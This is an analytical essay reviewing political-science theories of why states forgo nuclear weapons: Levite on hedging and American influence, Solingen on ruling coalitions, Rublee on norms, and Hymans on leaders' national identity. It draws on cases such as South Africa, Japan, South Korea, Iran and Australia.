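# Why States Give Up the Bomb: Levite, Solingen, Hymans and Rublee on Nuclear Restraint

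## Why so few states built the bomb, and Levite's account of reversal and hedging

Nuclear restraint means that a state does not acquire nuclear weapons. It includes states that never showed any interest in them and states that started toward a bomb but turned back, which political scientists call nuclear reversal. Few people in the early Cold War expected many states to do either. In March 1963 US President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine do today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and, though its government does not confirm it, Israel.

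Scholars disagree about why the forecast was so far off. Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former nuclear official, gives most of the credit to the United States. Etel Solingen looks at how ruling coalitions depend on the world economy, Jacques Hymans at leaders' ideas of the nation and at badly run programs, and Maria Rost Rublee at international norms. All four depart from the older view that a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious threat and has the means. That view explains why the Soviet Union built a bomb in response to the American one, and Pakistan in response to India's, but it predicts too many nuclear states. Many countries had dangerous neighbors and competent physicists, and most of them have no bomb.

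### What a bomb takes and what the treaty forbids

In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite and Dalton (2026) list five things a weapons program needs. The first is fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state has to make in specialized plants. The state also needs the expertise to build a warhead around that material, a missile or aircraft to carry the warhead, and military procedures for guarding, moving and firing it. The fifth is a political strategy for getting that far without being stopped. Fissile material attracts the most attention because it is the main bottleneck and outsiders can measure it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimates conservatively that a first weapon takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

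The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 created two classes of members. Five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons. All other members promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" any and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Many in the second class worried about what they were giving up. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, distinguishes two pledges they asked for in return: that the nuclear powers would not use or threaten nuclear weapons against them, and that someone would come to their aid if a nuclear power did.

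The treaty leaves its members considerable room to hedge. It does not define "manufacture", and a member can withdraw on ninety days' notice. Inspectors check whether a state's declarations about its nuclear material are correct and complete, but they have no routine mandate to investigate warhead design or missiles. Levite and Dalton say the negotiators understood this and allowed it because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep a way back to it. Several of the governments most interested in the bomb did not join in the early years, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. An essay on the history site Bunk compares the young treaty to a picket fence that sent a signal without stopping anyone.

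### Reversal and hedging

Levite begins *Never Say Never Again*, published in *International Security* in the winter of 2002–03, by complaining that scholars had put great effort into explaining why states want nuclear weapons but rather little into explaining why so many stop seeking them. He also thought they trusted their data too much, because nuclear programs are secret and governments have reasons both to hide them and to exaggerate them.

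Levite briefly reviews the proliferation worries of the time and then surveys the documented cases of reversal, a surprisingly large group. He defines reversal as starting toward nuclear weapons and then turning back, without necessarily giving up the ambition for good. A state can therefore count as a reverser while it keeps its laboratories, its specialists and some of its interest. This leads to Levite's main contribution, the idea of nuclear hedging, in which a state deliberately keeps the option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but holds back from building them. He places this strategy between pursuing the bomb and rolling a program back.

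Suppose a government builds a plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, runs it for ten years and then slows it down. An analyst who sorts states into those that are pursuing the bomb and those that are not will record a weapons program that began and later collapsed, and look for what changed the leaders' minds. But if the government was hedging, its leaders may never have changed their minds. They wanted the option of building a bomb, got it, and saw no reason to pay for more. Japan, which could probably build a weapon within months, is the usual example of a state in this position.

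The idea of hedging caught on. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin 2019) describes a spectrum of outcomes short of a full arsenal, whereas scholars used to classify states as either nuclear or non-nuclear. Shellenberger reports in *How Nations Go Nuclear* that the political scientist Vipin Narang counts hedging among four strategies of proliferation.

Levite concludes that policy should mainly aim to buy time, which follows fairly directly from his account of hedging. If many governments with suspicious programs have not yet decided to build a weapon, each year of delay is another in which a threat may fade, a leader may leave office or an ally may make a better offer.

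### South Africa, where reversal went all the way

Unlike a hedger, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and then dismantled them. It had not yet produced highly enriched uranium when, in 1977, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. Under pressure from both governments, it gave up the test but, as Levite and Dalton recount, continued the program in secret and soon had a handful of weapons. F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them around 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk disclosed the program to parliament in 1993.

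A hedger keeps the means to build a bomb and some idea of when it might want one. South Africa, by contrast, gave up both its finished weapons and its plan to have them, and it let inspectors in to check, though it still had some capability left. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that whatever a state has built from scratch once, it can build again. Full rollback makes a return slow and easy to notice, but not impossible.

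The South African case is also hard to explain by outside pressure alone. In 1977 both superpowers pressed South Africa, which called off a nuclear test but did not give up the bomb. It gave up its weapons later, as the Cold War in southern Africa was winding down and white minority rule was ending, and nonproliferation policy caused neither change.

### How much credit does the United States deserve?

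Levite's boldest claim is that proliferation has not been widespread "primarily" because the United States created a political climate that encouraged states to forgo nuclear weapons or restrain the programs they had. This implies that many more states would have gone ahead with nuclear weapons without that climate. It doesn't imply that American influence was always sufficient or always necessary. Pakistan and North Korea both got the bomb over American objections, and some governments may have stopped for reasons of their own.

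Nobody can observe that other world. *How Dangerous*, an essay on nuclear alarmism from the Cato Institute, concedes that costly American policies may have prevented a disaster but adds that such a claim is hard to prove or disprove. Most states also share the same climate, so it cannot by itself explain why Sweden stopped and Pakistan did not. Explaining that difference requires looking at what Washington did to particular governments.

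Levite's side of the argument is stronger here. Gavin notes that historians increasingly recognize how far the United States went to stop nuclear programs, among friends as well as enemies. Levite and Dalton give examples. While Sweden was exploring the bomb in the 1950s, it obtained American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. Italy seems to have deliberately drawn Washington's attention to a joint weapons project with France and Germany, and it ended up with a part in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. But in cases like Sweden's and Italy's, if the government was using its program as a bargaining chip, the prospect of American rewards may have helped keep the program going until American influence ended it.

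Most of these bargains involve security guarantees, a stronger state's promises to defend an ally, and for a long time there was little evidence about such promises. When Knopf reviewed the subject in 2010, he knew of only one earlier study that had tried to estimate whether the assurances connected with the NPT worked.

Rupal Mehta's later book, *Delaying Doomsday*, examines the bargaining with countries that started toward nuclear weapons and stopped short. In the chapter *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, she argues that outsiders can get a state to abandon a young program by negotiating with both rewards and penalties "in the shadow of military force". She tests this theory, allowing for two conditions that affect the odds of reversal: a change of leaders and the state's relationship with the United States. She also briefly contrasts Libya, which kept a failing program going for decades before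 giving it up, with China, which succeeded in building the bomb. She mainly finds that rewards and sanctions do persuade states to reverse, especially when backed by the threat of force.

That supports Levite's claim that outside influence is important, and narrows it. In Mehta's account, particular offers and threats, made to particular governments at favorable moments, matter more than a general climate. But governments choose whom to bargain with, and they may bargain hardest where they already expect to succeed. Some of the apparent effect of the inducements could therefore be due to characteristics of the targeted governments.

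Eleonora Mattiacci and Benjamin Jones use a statistical multistate model, which estimates separately how likely a state is to move from no program to pursuit, from pursuit to a weapon, and from pursuit back to no program. Most earlier work treated proliferation as a series of steps toward a weapon. Because their model estimates each move separately, the same factor can push in different directions at different stages, and they found two factors that do.

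One factor is nuclear latency, the technical capacity that a state has from civilian or other work. Latency makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, but it also makes a state with a weapons program more likely to give it up. Mattiacci and Jones argue that a government with good reactors and trained engineers loses less by closing its program because it could restart it more easily. This is close to what Levite would predict, since he expects states to reverse more readily when the decision is not final.

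The other finding is that the nonproliferation regime discourages states without a program from starting one, but makes states that already have a program less likely to turn back. This may be a selection effect: if the regime deters states with only a mild interest, those that start programs anyway are the determined ones. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that the regime helped mostly by preventing programs and did little to end them.

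### Counting the programs that stopped

How often nuclear programs stop depends on what counts as a program. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate*, codes the nuclear history of every state known to have taken an interest in the bomb. A summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, which helped publish the paper, lists thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons program, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. A second summary of the paper gives sixteen launched programs. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, compare the same ten with all 195 countries in the world.

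| Starting group | States | Got the bomb | Did not | Share that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries (Whitlark and Mehta) | 195 | 10 | 185 | 95% |
| Explored a program (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 21 | 68% |
| Launched a program (Bleek, first summary) | 17 | 10 | 7 | 41% |
| Launched a program (Bleek, second summary) | 16 | 10 | 6 | 38% |

South Africa is among the ten states that built the bomb. If its program counts as one that stopped, the share rises to 71 percent of the states that explored the bomb (22 of 31) and 47 percent of those that launched programs (8 of 17).

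So about two thirds of the states that explored the bomb never got one, but most of those that launched a program succeeded. The first figure is good evidence that interest in nuclear weapons is a poor guide to who will have them, which explains much of Kennedy's mistake. It is much weaker evidence that committed governments change course, because fourteen of the twenty-one states that stopped did so before launching a program, and in some of them "exploring" may have amounted to a few studies and a debate. The launched programs are better evidence of whether a serious effort can be reversed, and a smaller share of them ended without a bomb. There are so few cases that reclassifying one country changes the share by several percentage points, as the two summaries show.

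A state may fail to build the bomb without having chosen restraint. Outsiders halted Iraq's program by force, and bad management can ruin a program without anyone deciding to end it.

Levite later gave reason to doubt the larger figure. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, a chapter published by the Wilson Center, Levite (2019) argues that intelligence estimates of the time were alarmist and that later studies relied on them. Analysts saw work that could lead to a bomb and inferred that the government wanted one, when often there was "little or no genuine desire" for the weapon. Levite thinks the analysts failed to consider other motives for the same activity, most of which fall well short of a determination to have the bomb.

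If that is right, some governments celebrated for giving up the bomb never wanted it. If, hypothetically, five of Bleek's thirty-one explorers were listed by mistake, removing them would lower the share that stopped from 68 to 62 percent. This is a more serious problem for Levite's own earlier claim, because Washington cannot have talked a government out of something it did not want. The two positions are compatible, since the United States may have turned back the governments that were serious, but each false alarm leaves one fewer case as evidence of American influence.

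The fear that nuclear energy would spread the bomb distorted the estimates, but it may also have helped prevent that spread. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, worried governments adopted policies that made weapons work inside civilian programs easier to detect and sanctions more costly for the states that faced them.

### The threshold, and the war on Iran

Levite returned to hedging in July 2026, writing with Toby Dalton about its most advanced form, the nuclear threshold. A state at the threshold could have a first explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton distinguish this from latency, which in their usage is unintended and involves no plan for a weapon. They consider a state past the threshold once it has made its bomb cores and components and only needs to assemble them, as was the case for India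 and Pakistan in the 1990s.

The position is attractive because it satisfies hawks at home without alarming doves too much, gives a government something to trade, and violates no treaty. Yet few states have tried to stay there. Levite and Dalton offer three explanations, though they think none can be proved. Security guarantees and pressure persuaded some governments to pull back. Others judged that the threshold cost about as much as the bomb, or brought more risk than benefit, and so went further or settled for less. In a third group, domestic opposition to nuclear weapons stood in the way, sometimes along with a fear that such a large program, once under way, could not stop short of a weapon.

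The first of these explanations depends on allies' trust in Washington, and that trust is weakening. Poland's president has called for a security strategy based on "nuclear potential". Many South Korean politicians want their country to have the capability to build a weapon, and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. None of this amounts to a weapons program, but it is what one would expect to see early on if American protection had been holding these countries back. The next few years may therefore provide a better test of Levite's claim than the archives can.

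Iran, the hardest recent case, halted a crash weapons program in 2003, and for nearly two decades its hedging seemed to work. In *Iran’s Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (2022), Eisenstadt described a cautious policy that had made Iran an advanced threshold state and had avoided a military confrontation with the United States and Israel. By then Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 percent. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they began a broader war.

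*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* names three ways an unarmed state can deter an attack: it can threaten to build the bomb, threaten a delayed attack once it has one, or leave its enemy in doubt about what it already has. These failed to protect Iran. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), which mainly covers October 2023 to January 2025, finds that Iran became less secure as its capability grew. This is a correlation in one country during a regional war, and Israel had other reasons to fight. Still, the program seems to have helped bring on the attack. Levite and Dalton note that Israel had held back for years and struck only after it apparently concluded that Iran was moving past the threshold.

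Other governments could draw opposite lessons from this. One is that stopping short of the bomb is a mistake. Leaders in Tehran can compare what happened to Iran, Libya, Iraq and Ukraine with what happened to North Korea, which has the bomb and which nobody has invaded. The other is that approaching the threshold is itself dangerous, so a state without a survivable weapon should stay well away from it. Levite and Dalton expect that states may reach different conclusions.

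Iranians are having the same argument. In 2024 the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, warned that strikes would only delay the program and might push Tehran to build weapons. After the strikes of June 2025, Eisenstadt saw that danger but thought the strikes had also given Iranian supporters of hedging a better argument. As long as Israeli intelligence has penetrated the program and aircraft can reach it, a rush to build a bomb might well bring another attack before it succeeded.

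By October 2026, with the American war still going on, Iran faced a decision about whether to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026).

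## Economic openness or international norms: Solingen and Rublee

American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan but not on Pakistan and North Korea. Etel Solingen attributes the difference to how their leaders planned to stay in power. Governments that relied on exports and foreign loans had a lot to lose from a bomb program, while those that relied on self-sufficiency and nationalism had less to lose and something to gain. Maria Rost Rublee thinks this leaves out how international norms affect the value officials place on nuclear weapons.

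### How plans for staying in power shape nuclear choices

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, begins with a weakness in the usual security explanation. The threats to South Korea, Israel and Taiwan had been more or less constant for thirty years, but some of these countries had changed their nuclear policies. Insecurity also does not predict which policy a state will choose, because an insecure state can try to protect itself by building the bomb, hinting that it has one, or renouncing it in the hope that a rival will do the same.

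Solingen therefore looks at ruling coalitions, the groups whose support keeps a government in office. Internationalizing coalitions, which she called "liberalizing" in 1994, include exporters, large banks, skilled workers and officials in finance ministries and central banks. Inward-looking coalitions include firms that compete with imports, state employees, politicians who hand out jobs in state enterprises, and often parts of the military and nationalist or radical religious movements.

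A bomb program would threaten the growth on which an internationalizing government depends, because the United States and other suppliers have since the 1970s restricted trade, finance and technology for states that refuse full inspections. It would also conflict with economic reform at home. Nuclear programs tend to be large state enterprises that are hard to control and expensive to run, which is what reformers are trying to get rid of. Solingen says such leaders see little benefit in a nuclear program to begin with, so they are not simply trading away the bomb for money.

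An inward-looking government relies less on foreign lenders and markets, so it has less to lose from sanctions. A bomb program rewards the military and state industries that support the government, and the government can present the program as proof of national independence.

The theory applies only to states that considered the bomb after the NPT and a highly integrated world economy were in place, so it leaves out the first five nuclear powers. The 1994 article also mainly explains whether governments accept binding limits together with their neighbors, such as a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which is not quite the same as whether they build a bomb. Solingen calls the relationship probabilistic, and her examples include governments that had features of both types.

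Argentina and Brazil are probably Solingen's best example. Neither faced dangers like those in the Middle East, yet for over two decades both developed technology that could have led to weapons, and both rejected the NPT. Their military governments began to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980, which counts against the idea that democracy was the cause. The elected governments of the mid-1980s, which were cautious about economic reform, made only moderate progress. Then Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil took office with drastic plans to open their economies, and in November 1990 the two countries renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to inspect each other. Menem also took Argentina's nuclear program from the navy, which had controlled it for more than 35 years, and gave it to an official whose main goal was to privatize it. The timing fits the theory well, though the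 armed forces were losing political power in both countries at the time, which could have had a similar effect.

### Nine cases and the awkward ones

Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East.

| Country | How its rulers sought to stay in power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Growth through exports | Has the technology but no weapon |
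| South Korea | Growth through exports | Considered the bomb in 1971, ratified the NPT in 1975 |
| Taiwan | Growth through exports | Worked toward a nuclear option, then gave in to the United States |
| North Korea | Self-reliance | Built the bomb |
| Egypt | Inward-looking under Nasser, more open from 1974 | Showed interest, then ratified the NPT |
| Iran | More open under the shah, inward-looking after 1979 | Promoted a nuclear-weapon-free zone, then dropped the idea |
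| Iraq | State control and self-reliance | Pursued the bomb until outsiders dismantled the program |
| Israel | State-led at first, more open from the late 1960s | Has weapons but does not confirm it |
| Libya | Inward-looking | Pursued the bomb for decades, then gave up |

Each region has an exception, North Korea in East Asia and Egypt in the Middle East, and both fit the theory. North Korea had the most closed economy in a region of exporters. Egypt launched *infitah*, its policy of economic opening, in 1974, the same year it joined Iran in first proposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone. These exceptions are better evidence than the regional patterns, because countries in the same region share much besides economic policy.

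Israel is a harder case for Solingen's theory. Solingen traces its program to a small group around David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, who believed in a strong state role in the economy. Levi Eshkol, who succeeded Ben-Gurion, wanted export-led growth and American support, and reportedly tried to rein in the program. So the theory helps explain the timing. But Israel's economy later became far more open, and Israel kept its weapons. Economic openness may discourage a government from starting a program without persuading it to give up weapons it already has.

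India is a similar case from outside the nine. Solingen noted in 1994 that the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party wanted both to keep out foreign investment and to deploy nuclear weapons. The party came to power in 1998 and tested a bomb within weeks, as the theory would predict. But India then continued to open its economy while keeping the bomb, which the theory explains less easily.

### Was it just American pressure?

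The obvious alternative explanation for South Korea's and Taiwan's restraint is that the United States both protected and threatened them. When South Korean president Park Chung-hee began a weapons program, the United States threatened a major break in economic relations, and Park cancelled the program.

In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book, Solingen agrees that alliances "undeniably played significant roles" but asks why American pressure worked. North Korea pursued the bomb despite having the protection of China and the Soviet Union. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya gave up their nuclear weapons programs without a superpower's guarantee. American protection was also not very reassuring at the time. South Korean leaders had watched the United States lose interest in Vietnam and reconcile with China, and Taiwan would soon lose its defense treaty.

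Solingen argues that these governments gave in because of how they had chosen to rule. South Korea's economy was growing by over 10 percent a year with American and Japanese money, and Park's hold on power depended on that growth. Taiwan's ruling party needed export markets, foreign investment and large currency reserves to make up for its diplomatic isolation. She adds that they chose alliance over self-reliance because of the same economic strategy.

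This is a good answer to the claim that American pressure was sufficient, but it does less to show that economic openness would have been enough without that pressure. Park was already pursuing export-led growth when he started his program, and he stopped after the American threat. Openness seems to have given Washington something to threaten. The South Korean case supports a combination of the two explanations, and Solingen herself says that introducing a neglected cause does not make the others irrelevant.

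In their review essay *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) place *Nuclear Logics* at the cutting edge of the field but find a tendency to overinterpret evidence. Solingen's theory carries this risk because most governments mix openness with protection, so an analyst who already knows what a country did about the bomb can easily find a coalition to match.

### Rublee's three routes to restraint

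Only four states have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT came into force in 1970. Rublee, in *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, uses social psychology to explain why nearly all the others complied, and separates three things that look alike from outside:

- Persuasion: officials' preferences really change, so they no longer want the bomb.
- Social conformity: their preferences stay the same, but they hold back to gain social rewards or avoid social penalties.
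- Identification: they follow the actions of another state that is important to them, from desire or habit.

All three can lead a government to sign the same treaty, but some will probably last longer than others. Officials who have lost interest in the bomb are likely to hold back even if nobody would punish them for building it. Those who only conform will probably reconsider when other governments stop caring, and some might cheat if they expected to get away with it. A government that identifies with another state is likely to change course when that state does. Observers can learn little from the signature itself, since Iraq and Libya both belonged to the NPT while they pursued the bomb.

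Rublee (2009), in *Nonproliferation Norms*, applies this framework to Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. She argues that the treaty and the movement around it created a social environment that influences how much officials value nuclear weapons, though she does not deny that security matters. She warns that if this environment decays, states that have forgone nuclear weapons may reconsider.

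Social conformity is hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit calculation. A government that gives up the bomb to avoid isolation has made such a calculation, and an isolated country usually loses money as well as esteem. Libya gave up its program in 2003 after years of sanctions. Its leaders may have wanted respectability, foreign investment in their oil fields, or both, and they would have done much the same thing in each case.

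The Egyptian case is only slightly clearer. Egypt's long campaign for a nuclear-weapon-free zone is what we would expect if its government took the norm seriously. But Solingen notes that several prominent supporters of Nasser's old policies kept advocating nuclear weapons, so the Egyptian elite as a whole had not lost interest. In Sweden and West Germany, the main alternative to a normative explanation is American protection rather than economic openness, since both had open economies and Sweden explored the bomb anyway, before the treaty existed.

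A few kinds of evidence could separate the effects of norms from those of material interests. If disapproval matters in itself, governments should respond to criticism from countries that have no means of punishing them, and officials should worry in private about hypocrisy and reputation as well as trade and aid. Researchers could also look for periods when the norm weakened while sanctions stayed in place, or the reverse. Japan provides some of this evidence because several of its secret studies of the bomb later became public.

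### Japan

In *The Future of Japanese Nuclear Policy*, Rublee (2009) identifies four periods in which Japanese elites seriously considered the bomb. The first followed China's nuclear test in 1964, when the government ordered a secret study. The study produced a technical and economic report in 1968 and a political one in 1970, and found no technical obstacle. A bomb would have made Japan less dependent on the United States and restored some national pride, but it would have strained relations with Washington, taken money from economic growth, alarmed the region and probably left Japan isolated. The reports advised against building one.

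In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato pledged that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them into the country, commitments known as the three non-nuclear principles. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, and the delay made other governments suspicious. Rublee attributes the delay to a divided society. The left wanted assurances that the three principles were not negotiable. The right wing of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted security guarantees and protection for civilian nuclear energy. Most officials in the middle thought that refusing to ratify would cause an unthinkable rift with the United States.

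In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT just as other members were asking Japan to support making the treaty permanent. Japan hesitated, partly because a small but influential group in the LDP wanted to preserve a nuclear option, but then agreed. Two years later Defense Agency officials secretly wrote a 31-page report that apparently contained a plan for a weapons program. According to a spokesman, they dropped the plan because they feared it would violate the treaty, undermine the American military presence and provoke a backlash in Asia.

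North Korea's 2006 nuclear test prompted another secret study, which estimated that building even a small stockpile would take at least three years. Senior LDP politicians called for a debate on the bomb, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe did not dismiss them, although politicians who had raised the subject before had lost their jobs. But Abe reaffirmed the three principles, and in a newspaper poll a month after the test, 80 percent of respondents wanted to keep them. *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, published in *International Security*, also finds negligible support for an independent Japanese bomb.

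Solingen thinks the alliance, the ruling party's economic strategy, public aversion to nuclear weapons and institutional constraints together made Japan's nuclear restraint virtually inevitable. She gives the economic strategy a special role because it held the others together. Under the postwar Yoshida Doctrine, Japan relied on the United States for defense so it could concentrate on growth. American pressure does not explain the crucial decisions of the 1970s very well. Solingen describes that decade as the alliance's lowest point, when President Nixon and other American officials signaled that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb and perhaps even welcome it.

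That episode is also a problem for identification as an explanation of Japan's restraint, at least if Japan was following the United States, because Tokyo did not act on Washington's hint at a change of course.

Rublee's evidence suggests that some Japanese officials were persuaded to oppose nuclear weapons and that others conformed to the norm against them. One defense official who had studied nuclear strategy in the West said of nuclear weapons, "More instinctively, I hate them." Others said that politicians avoid the subject because they could lose their seats over it. Small groups such as Peace Depot compare the government's disarmament pledges with its actions and pass the results to newspapers, and a Japanese ambassador acknowledged that such groups limit the government's options. Defense experts told Rublee that the nuclear debate was never as intense again after ratification, because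 Japan had made a commitment and they thought the country was unlikely to break its commitments.

However, much of this evidence concerns antinuclear feeling inside Japan, which grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki rather than a treaty. Rublee's best evidence that the international norm mattered is the rejected plan of 1995. The officials involved worried about violating the treaty and being accused of hypocrisy, which are social concerns. But they also worried about the American alliance, so even here the norm was not the only influence. Some of her other evidence fits Solingen's argument better. Japan's nuclear power industry opposed even talking about the bomb because it depended on imported uranium and feared that foreign suppliers would cut it off.

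The two theories disagree more about Japan's future than about its past. If world trade broke down while the NPT stayed strong, Solingen would expect Japanese restraint to weaken, and Rublee would expect most of it to survive. If several countries left the treaty without much punishment while trade stayed open, Rublee would have more reason to doubt Japan's restraint, and Solingen would expect exporters to keep opposing the bomb. A collapse of American protection would distinguish the theories less clearly. In East Asia Forum in 2017, Solingen wrote that doubts about the alliance made the region's open economies more important as barriers to proliferation, but she also asked whether that openness could last without American support.

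### What the statistics add

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and treated exploring, pursuing and acquiring the bomb as separate stages. They found that countries less integrated into the world economy were generally more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but that external threats and economic development mattered too. This partly supports Solingen, though a country's volume of trade is only a rough measure of who governs it and how. Seeking the bomb could also be partly a cause of low trade, since states that pursue it tend to lose trade to sanctions.

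Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, gives a reason for caution about all such findings. He tested many proposed causes of proliferation more strictly, including by checking whether they helped predict cases left out of the original estimates. Most explained little. Because there have been so few nuclear programs, a result can easily depend on which countries and variables a researcher includes.

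Treaty membership is even harder to interpret. NPT members rarely build the bomb, but governments that have already decided against it have the least reason to stay out. Solingen points out this selection bias and reports that few of her nine cases strongly support the treaty regime as the main reason for restraint. She doesn't rule out that better data on other states could support that explanation. Mattiacci and Jones find that the regime discourages new programs, which is some evidence in its favor.

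### Both accounts in 2026

The NPT's members met for four weeks in 2026 to review the treaty, but the meeting ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Hossain (2026) reports in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* that the members failed to agree even though the final draft had weakened much of the language on the nuclear powers' obligations to the other members. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said it was wrong for the nuclear powers to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

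If Nakamitsu is right, the norm depends on governments believing the treaty is fair, and conformity should weaken as they stop believing it. Solingen doubts that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm is the main driver of proliferation. She thinks it gives inward-looking politicians a pretext and puts their domestic opponents in a harder position. Two failed conferences before this one did not lead to new nuclear states, which suggests that the norm can survive considerable diplomatic embarrassment. It may also mean that the norm never restrained most governments.

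South Korea is a more direct test. In 1994 Solingen saw little public or government support for a South Korean bomb. A Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 people in late August 2026 found 65 percent in favor and 30 percent against (margin of error 3.1 points), according to a Japan Times report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). The poll followed President Trump's sudden order to cut back joint military exercises.

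The norm has evidently not persuaded most of the South Korean public, whatever its effect on officials. The poll is less of a problem for Solingen, whose theory concerns the groups that keep a government in power. People can tell a pollster they support a bomb without facing any consequences, but South Korea's exporters would have to live with any sanctions. An American threat to the economy stopped Park's program in the 1970s, so that case doesn't show whether business interests could have stopped it by themselves. If Washington became willing to tolerate a South Korean bomb, they might have to stop a program without American pressure.

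## Leaders' identity and mismanaged programs: Hymans's two theories

Solingen and Rublee look for what holds governments back from nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans thinks most leaders need little to hold them back, because the consequences of building a bomb are so uncertain that few people want to take the risk. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he therefore asks why any leader wants a bomb. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he asks why so many governments that decide to build one fail.

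### Fear, pride and the decision to build

The first theory depends on a leader's national identity conception, a settled view of what the nation stands for and how high it ranks. Leaders form this view by comparing their nation with a particular rival or partner. Some think the two countries belong to a wider community despite their differences, while others see them only as opponents. Leaders also differ on whether their nation is at least the other's equal or will always rank below it. These two dimensions give four types. The chapter that sets out the theory, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, connects each type to a likely policy.

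| Type | View of the rival | View of the nation's rank | Likely nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Us against them | Equal or superior | Seeks the bomb |
| Oppositional subaltern | Us against them | Inferior | Seeks a stronger state's nuclear protection |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Part of a wider community | Equal or superior | Develops nuclear technology and may reject the NPT, but does not seek the bomb |
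| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Part of a wider community | Inferior | Supports the NPT and does not seek the bomb |

Hymans thinks leaders need both fear of a rival and pride in the nation to decide to build the bomb, and only the oppositional nationalist has both. Fear makes the rival look more dangerous, makes a leader worse at taking in ambiguous information, and creates pressure to act quickly. The bomb is also a powerful symbol that can make a frightened leader feel less afraid, even if its military value is doubtful. A frightened leader without pride looks for a protector, while one who is also proud believes the country can build a credible deterrent, underestimates the risk of accidents, and would rather act alone than accept help.

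Hymans expects oppositional nationalists to decide quickly, without much study of the alternatives. He says that an oppositional nationalist's rise to power is practically enough to produce a decision to build the bomb, as long as the country has some nuclear experience and fairly intensive dealings with its rival, and the leader has reasonable control over the state.

Hymans tested the theory on France, India, Australia and Argentina. He estimated that all four had the technical capacity for a bomb by 1961. All four also faced a stronger power and had an influential nuclear bureaucracy, yet only France and India built the bomb.

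Hymans classified leaders by measuring how they portrayed the outside world in their major speeches. He scored their solidarity with a particular rival and their sense of the nation's status relative to it. *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* gives the results for thirty years of Australian foreign policy speeches. Two prime ministers, John Gorton and William McMahon, fell in the oppositional nationalist corner of his graph. Gorton was the only prime minister who tried to get a bomb, and McMahon tried to stop him.

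### Australia, from speeches to decision

Robert Menzies, prime minister from 1949 to 1966, feared Asian communism but did not believe Australia could defend itself, which makes him an oppositional subaltern. *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000), an article that uses an earlier version of the theory, recounts how Menzies let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia from 1952. He asked for nothing in return because he wanted to tie Britain to Australia's defense.

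Menzies came closest to wanting a bomb in 1961. On June 6 the chiefs of staff warned that China might explode a device by the end of the year. A week later the cabinet decided to support a nuclear test ban on condition that Britain recognized an obligation to provide a nuclear capability if Australia ever needed one. Menzies was asking for British weapons in a major war and was not planning an Australian arsenal. By 1963 the Chinese threat seemed less immediate, and Australia joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty without that condition.

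Gorton shared Menzies's fear but had more confidence in Australia. As a senator in 1957, he called on the government to "secure for this country some measure of atomic or hydrogen defense" because he did not want to depend entirely on American and British bombs. The government did not adopt his view even after China's first test in 1964. Menzies and his successor, Harold Holt, responded to the test by sending troops to Vietnam and hosting American military facilities, again to bind a strong ally to Australia. Holt died in a swimming accident in December 1967, and Gorton replaced him.

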